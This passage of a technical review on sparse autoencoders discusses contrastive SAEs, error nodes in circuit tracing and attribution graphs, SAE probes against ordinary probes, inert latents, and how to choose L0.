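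SCALPEL adds a contrastive loss to the usual reconstruction loss and L1 penalty. The positives are tokens from texts about the same person, including paraphrases and versions translated into another language and back. The negatives come from texts about other people and from general articles. SCALPEL divides the latents into two blocks, one for what all the texts share and one for what sets each person apart, and only those in the second block are candidates for removal.

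To measure selectivity, Zehavi and colleagues divided a latent's average activity on texts about one person by its average activity on other text. For the five best latents per person, the mean ratio was about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with a contrastive loss on a single block, and 24.5 with the two-block design. They then tested unlearning by subtracting the selected latents' contributions from the activations. The score was the model's average probability of answering correctly about people it should remember, minus the same probability for people it should forget. While tuning each method on three language models, they reached scores of 0.07 to 0.31 with ordinary SAEs and 0.52 to 0.53 with contrastive ones. The one-block and two-block designs scored almost the same, so selectivity beyond some level seems to improve this score little.

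They do not report how the contrastive loss changed reconstruction error. Their proof that it makes latents more selective assumes that a selective code exists with comparable reconstruction error. There is reason to expect some increase in error, because the contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when all tokens from texts about one person have the same code, apart from its overall size. One token may concern a birthplace and another a book title, and a decoder cannot rebuild both activations from the same pattern of latents. The separate block for shared structure may reduce this conflict by recording some of these differences.

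*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar division, with neighbouring tokens as the positive pairs. It applies the contrastive loss to only one group of latents, so that this group represents what stays constant along a passage, such as its subject. The remaining latents can represent what changes from one token to the next. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the positive pairs are the same image patch in consecutive frames. That paper describes the two losses as competing for the SAE's limited number of active latents, with the weight on the contrastive loss determining the balance between fidelity and usefulness for a task.

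Zehavi and colleagues avoid part of the accuracy loss by keeping the original activation and subtracting only the selected latents' contributions, which preserves everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. When they instead replaced the activation with the full reconstruction, the model did worse on the text it was supposed to remember, even before they removed any latents.

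## What a sparse code can and cannot explain about a model

When researchers use a sparse code to explain a model, they may be claiming that the code carries the information the model uses, that its latents match variables the model computes with, or that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour as we would expect from the latent's label. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A good trade-off curve supports only part of the first claim.

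### What each claim needs as evidence

Suppose a model represents "plural subject" and "past tense" as two perpendicular directions, and later layers read them separately to choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". An SAE with k = 1 has one latent for present plurals, one for past singulars, and one for past plurals that points along the sum of the two directions. Its reconstruction is exact, so the code carries everything the later layers need, but no latent matches the model's variable for "plural". Someone who saw the present-plural latent active on "The teachers" might label it "plural subject" and expect that deleting it would make verbs singular. Deleting it would change "are" to "is" but leave "were" unchanged, because the latent is inactive on past plurals. The true dictionary, with one latent for each of the model's two directions, would again have higher error at k = 1 because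 it could use only one of them on past plurals.

To check that a code carries the information behind a behaviour, researchers can replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure that behaviour. A trade-off curve gives only an average over ordinary text. If the behaviour depends on one token in a thousand, and the replacement raises the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, this adds only 0.002 nats to the average. Deshpande's SAEs, for example, preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better on web text but did worse on indirect object identification.

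It is harder to establish that a latent matches a variable. The latent should be active whenever the property is present, including in kinds of text that nobody examined when labelling it, and later layers should respond to the latent. To test what a label implies about the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the latent and measure both what should change and what should stay the same. A latent can pass this test without matching a variable. For example, pushing an activation far enough along a "plural" direction may change the verb even if the encoder never uses that latent on plural sentences.

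### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Circuit studies have to do something with the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept it as a component of its own. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

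$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

where ε is the SAE's error, which held 1% to 15% of the variance. Each latent and each error vector then became a node in a graph of the model's computation. Since the nodes add up to the original activations, the graph as a whole computes exactly what the model does.

To find the nodes that matter, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure m of the model's preference between two verb forms. A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt. Running the model once per node would be slow, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

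$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{other}} - a)$$

If a latent's value goes from 0 to 3 and its gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. In practice, the gradient was averaged over ten points between the two values, which is more accurate. The circuit keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effects.

Marks and colleagues then set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the preference survived. They call this faithfulness:

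$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Averaged over four kinds of verb agreement, circuits of SAE features and error nodes reached a faithfulness above one half with fewer than 100 nodes, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the SAEs, because each error node is an uninterpreted vector of 512 numbers. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, faithfulness fell severely, even in large circuits. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers reduced it less.

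They also ran the reverse test, deleting a circuit and keeping everything else. Deleting a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the errors left in place. The errors alone were therefore not enough for the task, but they may still be necessary for it, because a computation that needs two inputs fails when either is missing.

One circuit was small enough to interpret by hand. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". Some latents detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to that point. The circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. If the correct verb scores 4 units higher than the wrong one in the full model, and the two score equally in the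 empty circuit, then the correct verb scores 0.84 units higher in this circuit. This interpretation may well be true of the nodes it covers, but the circuit accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour, and some of its nodes are reconstruction errors.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply the same idea to larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their latents approximate the layer's computation as well as its result. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million latents, an average L0 of 88 and a normalised error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder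 with 30 million latents had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

When transcoder latents replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back as a fixed vector and freeze the attention patterns. The result matches the original model's output perfectly, but adding the errors back guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the latents capture what the original layers compute.

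The graph then shows how much each node contributes to each later one. Error nodes have outputs but no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. Two scores measure how much of the influence on the output comes from these nodes. If a latent receives 3 units of input from other latents, 1 from the prompt's tokens and 1 from errors, the graph accounts for 80% of its input. The completeness score averages this share over all nodes, giving more weight to those that influence the output more. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error.

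On a representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, but missing input compounds along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. If each step independently keeps 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the second, the share left after an average path is 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 or 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. Much of the cross-layer design's advantage therefore seems to come from shorter paths rather than a better account of each step.

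Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count what they remove as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the paper leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

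Given these figures, one cannot claim that such a circuit is complete. With a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the traced influence starts at an error node, so the graph could be missing a second mechanism. It can still support the narrower claim that the mechanism it shows contributes to the output. For some prompts, it cannot support even that claim. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so they could not trace what made the model refuse. A larger dictionary may not solve this, since Engels and colleagues found that part of an SAE's error hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows.

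Even a transcoder that matches every output on its training data could compute those outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by changing latents and comparing the effects in the error-corrected copy with those in the real model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. For single connections, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first latent. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own experiment.

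The latents may also represent the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A "say during" variable should be active on all twelve, but they found no latent that was, and latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. They grouped related latents by hand, which helps readers but adds human judgement to the explanation.

Attribution graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because they treat those patterns as fixed. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "B", and the graph attributes this to the "B" token earlier in the prompt. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer through attention. Error nodes don't measure this gap, so a graph can have a high completeness score and still miss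 the interesting step.

Tracing circuits in the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that these circuits can also be sparse, which would answer the objection that they need too many neurons. If that holds widely, an SAE's reconstruction error would be worth accepting only if its units were easier to interpret than neurons.

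### What contrastive codes explain

CSR encodes embeddings that go only to a search system, which compares them, and not to any later layers. Because CSR has a decoder, anyone can check whether its codes carry the embeddings' information by measuring the unexplained variance and testing whether the reconstructions rank search results in the same order as the originals.

High accuracy with the codes themselves cannot replace this check, because it shows only that the code keeps what separates the inputs in the test. The cat–dog code separated the animals perfectly while keeping 10% of the variance. A score above the original's is a warning sign, as it was for ScopeSAE. In Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search test, contrastive codes outscored the full embeddings, so they cannot be a faithful account of how the embeddings rank passages. Even an exact reconstruction would describe only what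 the embedding contains. Explaining how the model computed it would also require codes for the earlier layers.

Sparse CLIP has no decoder to check, but its code is the model's own output, so any system that uses the output uses the code directly, with nothing lost in between. To test the code in another system, Qin and colleagues connected the sparser of their two image encoders to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and trained the pair to answer questions about images. The pair scored 41.7 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, and 70.6 on questions about diagrams, compared with 39.6 and 67.2 with the dense encoder. On two other tests, the scores with the two encoders were within half a point of each other.

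They also tested whether changing the latents affects the system's behaviour as their labels predict. They labelled each latent with the words that activate it most strongly. For each of 50,000 photographs, they switched off the latents most active for the correct category and raised those for a random other category. The system's description moved away from the old category and towards the new one, which is direct evidence for the labels, at least for common objects. When they changed many latents strongly, the system began to produce abnormally long answers. Changing one or two latents moderately worked best.

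A sparse code leaves the layers beneath it unexplained, because nothing in the training makes their activations sparse or readable. A latent for "dog" identifies the encoder's result but not how the encoder computed it. Qin and colleagues add that findings about their sparse models do not directly apply to existing dense CLIP models. A latent's label may not even hold throughout one training run. One latent responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

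### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should do well, especially when training data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, encoded them with public SAEs, chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

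Kantamneni and colleagues chose one method per task by its score on separate validation data, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score would favour SAEs by luck alone. They chose first from the baselines only, then from the baselines and SAE probes together. Under ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. In a direct comparison with up to half the labels flipped at random, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on the activations.

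SAE probes also performed worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, which an automated system had labelled "mentions of living rooms", separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Because it detected only the English expression, tests on English text would not have exposed the wrong label.

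An earlier Anthropic study, which took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens, using a learned weighting similar to attention.

The experiment also compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024. Reconstruction improved over that period, but probing results improved only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is on downstream tasks.

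Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 in detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

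They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The number of latents in the probe cannot explain this, since the probe could use the whole reconstruction. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to read. This is a separate problem from whether its latents matched the right concept.

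Because of this and negative results elsewhere on unlearning and steering, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and that future work should do less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and instead study the causes of failures like absorption. They did not give up on SAEs altogether, and Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the post, led the release of Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

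### Accurate directions, inactive latents

An SAE can learn the right direction for a feature and still not use it when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in SAEs with 128 latents, using a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The table gives averages over three training runs.

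| k | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

The SAE with the best reconstruction has the worst dictionary. Each of the 22 features is present on only 5% of inputs, so about one is active at a time, and every k in the table is larger than the data require. At k = 9 and 13, the code may use more latents than the activation has dimensions, so it can reconstruct well with almost any set of directions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too high an L0 causes this kind of damage.

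Bal then presented each feature alone and checked whether its closest latent was ever active. A latent that is never active is causally inert, meaning that deleting it changes nothing. In the SAE with k = 13, the closest latent was inert for 17 of the 22 features (77%). The paper's abstract gives this 77% as a share of features that passed the recovery test, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In the SAE with k = 4, all 22 features passed, and the closest latent was inert for two of them.

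Bal retrained both SAEs with a stricter procedure for reproducing results. The SAE with k = 4 again recovered all 22 features, with two inert. The one with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22, with three inert. It had recovered 11% before, so its results depend heavily on the training run.

All the inert matches in the retrained SAEs came from pairs of features that the toy model stores in opposite directions. For example, one latent pointed along feature 1 and so away from feature 8. Because the test ignored the sign of the cosine, it matched this latent to both features, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997 for feature 8. The latent was active on every input with feature 1 but on none with feature 8. A test that took the sign into account would not have matched it to feature 8. Since latent activations cannot be negative, the SAE probably represents feature 8 with other latents, which the audit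 did not examine because it checked only the closest one.

The same latent could still steer feature 8. Forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised feature 8 in the toy model's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. So a latent that is useless for detection can still have a direction that changes behaviour usefully. People have to check that a latent is active when the concept is present before they use it to monitor a model, and test the intervention itself before they use it to steer.

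Evidence from real models is limited. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matching latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 small. With the cosine similarity threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those matches was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent may be a mixture of features, or the concept directions, each estimated from 16 prompts, may have been too noisy to match properly.

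### Finding unknown concepts

Some researchers accept the negative results but think they come from the wrong kind of task. *Position* (2025) distinguishes tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. Probing for harmful intent starts from a known concept with labelled examples, so a method trained on those labels has an advantage. An auditor looking for the biases in a model's decisions, or a doctor looking for the properties of a patient's notes that predict an outcome, does not have the concept yet. The paper argues that SAEs are well suited to such discovery, and that failures on known concepts should not discourage their use for it.

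The critics' own experiments offer some evidence that SAEs can find unknown concepts. By examining SAE latents, Smith and colleagues found formatting differences, such as closing brackets, that would have let a probe separate harmful from harmless prompts without using their content. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the activations of a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, the vote differed from 25% of the labels. Through another latent, active mainly on punctuation, they found that the machine-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that an ordinary logistic regression could have led them to both of their discoveries. These examples do not show that SAEs find more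 unknown concepts than simpler methods would.

Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raised another objection to the probing tests. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better, because restricting a classifier to a few concepts is not guaranteed to improve it. Kantamneni and colleagues list the same possibility among their limitations. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concept. The probe's drop in performance on reconstructions supports this reply for that SAE and task, since a perfect SAE would not have lost the information.

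Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovery. He puts more in controlling what a model relies on when no data can separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. It then traced the classifier's circuit, examined the circuit's 67 latents and deleted the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

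That is good evidence that the labels predicted the effect of deleting those latents together. It is weaker evidence that the task needed an SAE, because other researchers later got good results by deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to help on tasks without that kind of shortcut.

A commenter in the same discussion as Marks proposed testing whether an SAE's latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of using human concepts. This would be a fairer test of whether the latents match the variables the model uses. A model may represent something close to "harmful intent" that differs from the benchmark's definition, and an SAE that found it would score badly on the benchmark despite describing the model accurately.

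### Choosing L0 for exploring, tracing and classifying

A low to moderate L0 makes sense for exploration, because a person has to read the active latents. SAEBench found that written descriptions predict a latent's activity best at low L0. Very low values blend features and make general latents miss some cases they should cover, so the benchmark's compromise of 50 to 150 is a reasonable starting point. Errors also matter less during exploration, because a researcher can test a hypothesis on the model without the SAE.

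Smith and colleagues warn that the usual interpretability score can be a misleading guide to this choice, because it averages over latents picked at random from the dictionary. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, and 20 uninterpretable latents are active on every token. Those 20 are only 0.1% of the dictionary, so they hardly affect the average, but they are a fifth of the active latents a reader sees on an average token. Weighting each latent by how often it is active corrects for this.

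Tracing circuits calls for a higher L0, because missing input compounds along each path. But a higher L0 also makes the graph larger. With 100 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 latent nodes and up to 2 million connections, and doubling L0 raises these to 4,000 and 8 million. Pruning can then remove latents that don't affect the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues could cut the number of nodes tenfold this way, while losing about 20% in completeness. But pruning can't restore a latent that the code left out. SAEs with a high L0 also tended to do better on SAEBench's RAVEL test. No study discussed here varied L0 alone and measured the effect on circuits, so the case for a higher L0 rests mostly on the argument that missing input compounds. A direct test would take SAEs that differ only in L0, prune their graphs to the same number of nodes, and compare how much influence still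 comes from errors.

The evidence best supports using ordinary probes on the activations, rather than an SAE, to classify inputs by a known property, since these probes take less compute and are usually more accurate. If people need to read the classifier's inputs, an SAE with a high L0 is better. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with a higher L0 at each dictionary size they tested, while dictionary size mattered little, and they used the highest L0 available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probes performed best at an L0 of about 200. A single latent used as an alarm, with no probe to set its threshold, needs a lower L0, closer to the 25 to 100 that worked well for the first-letter latents.
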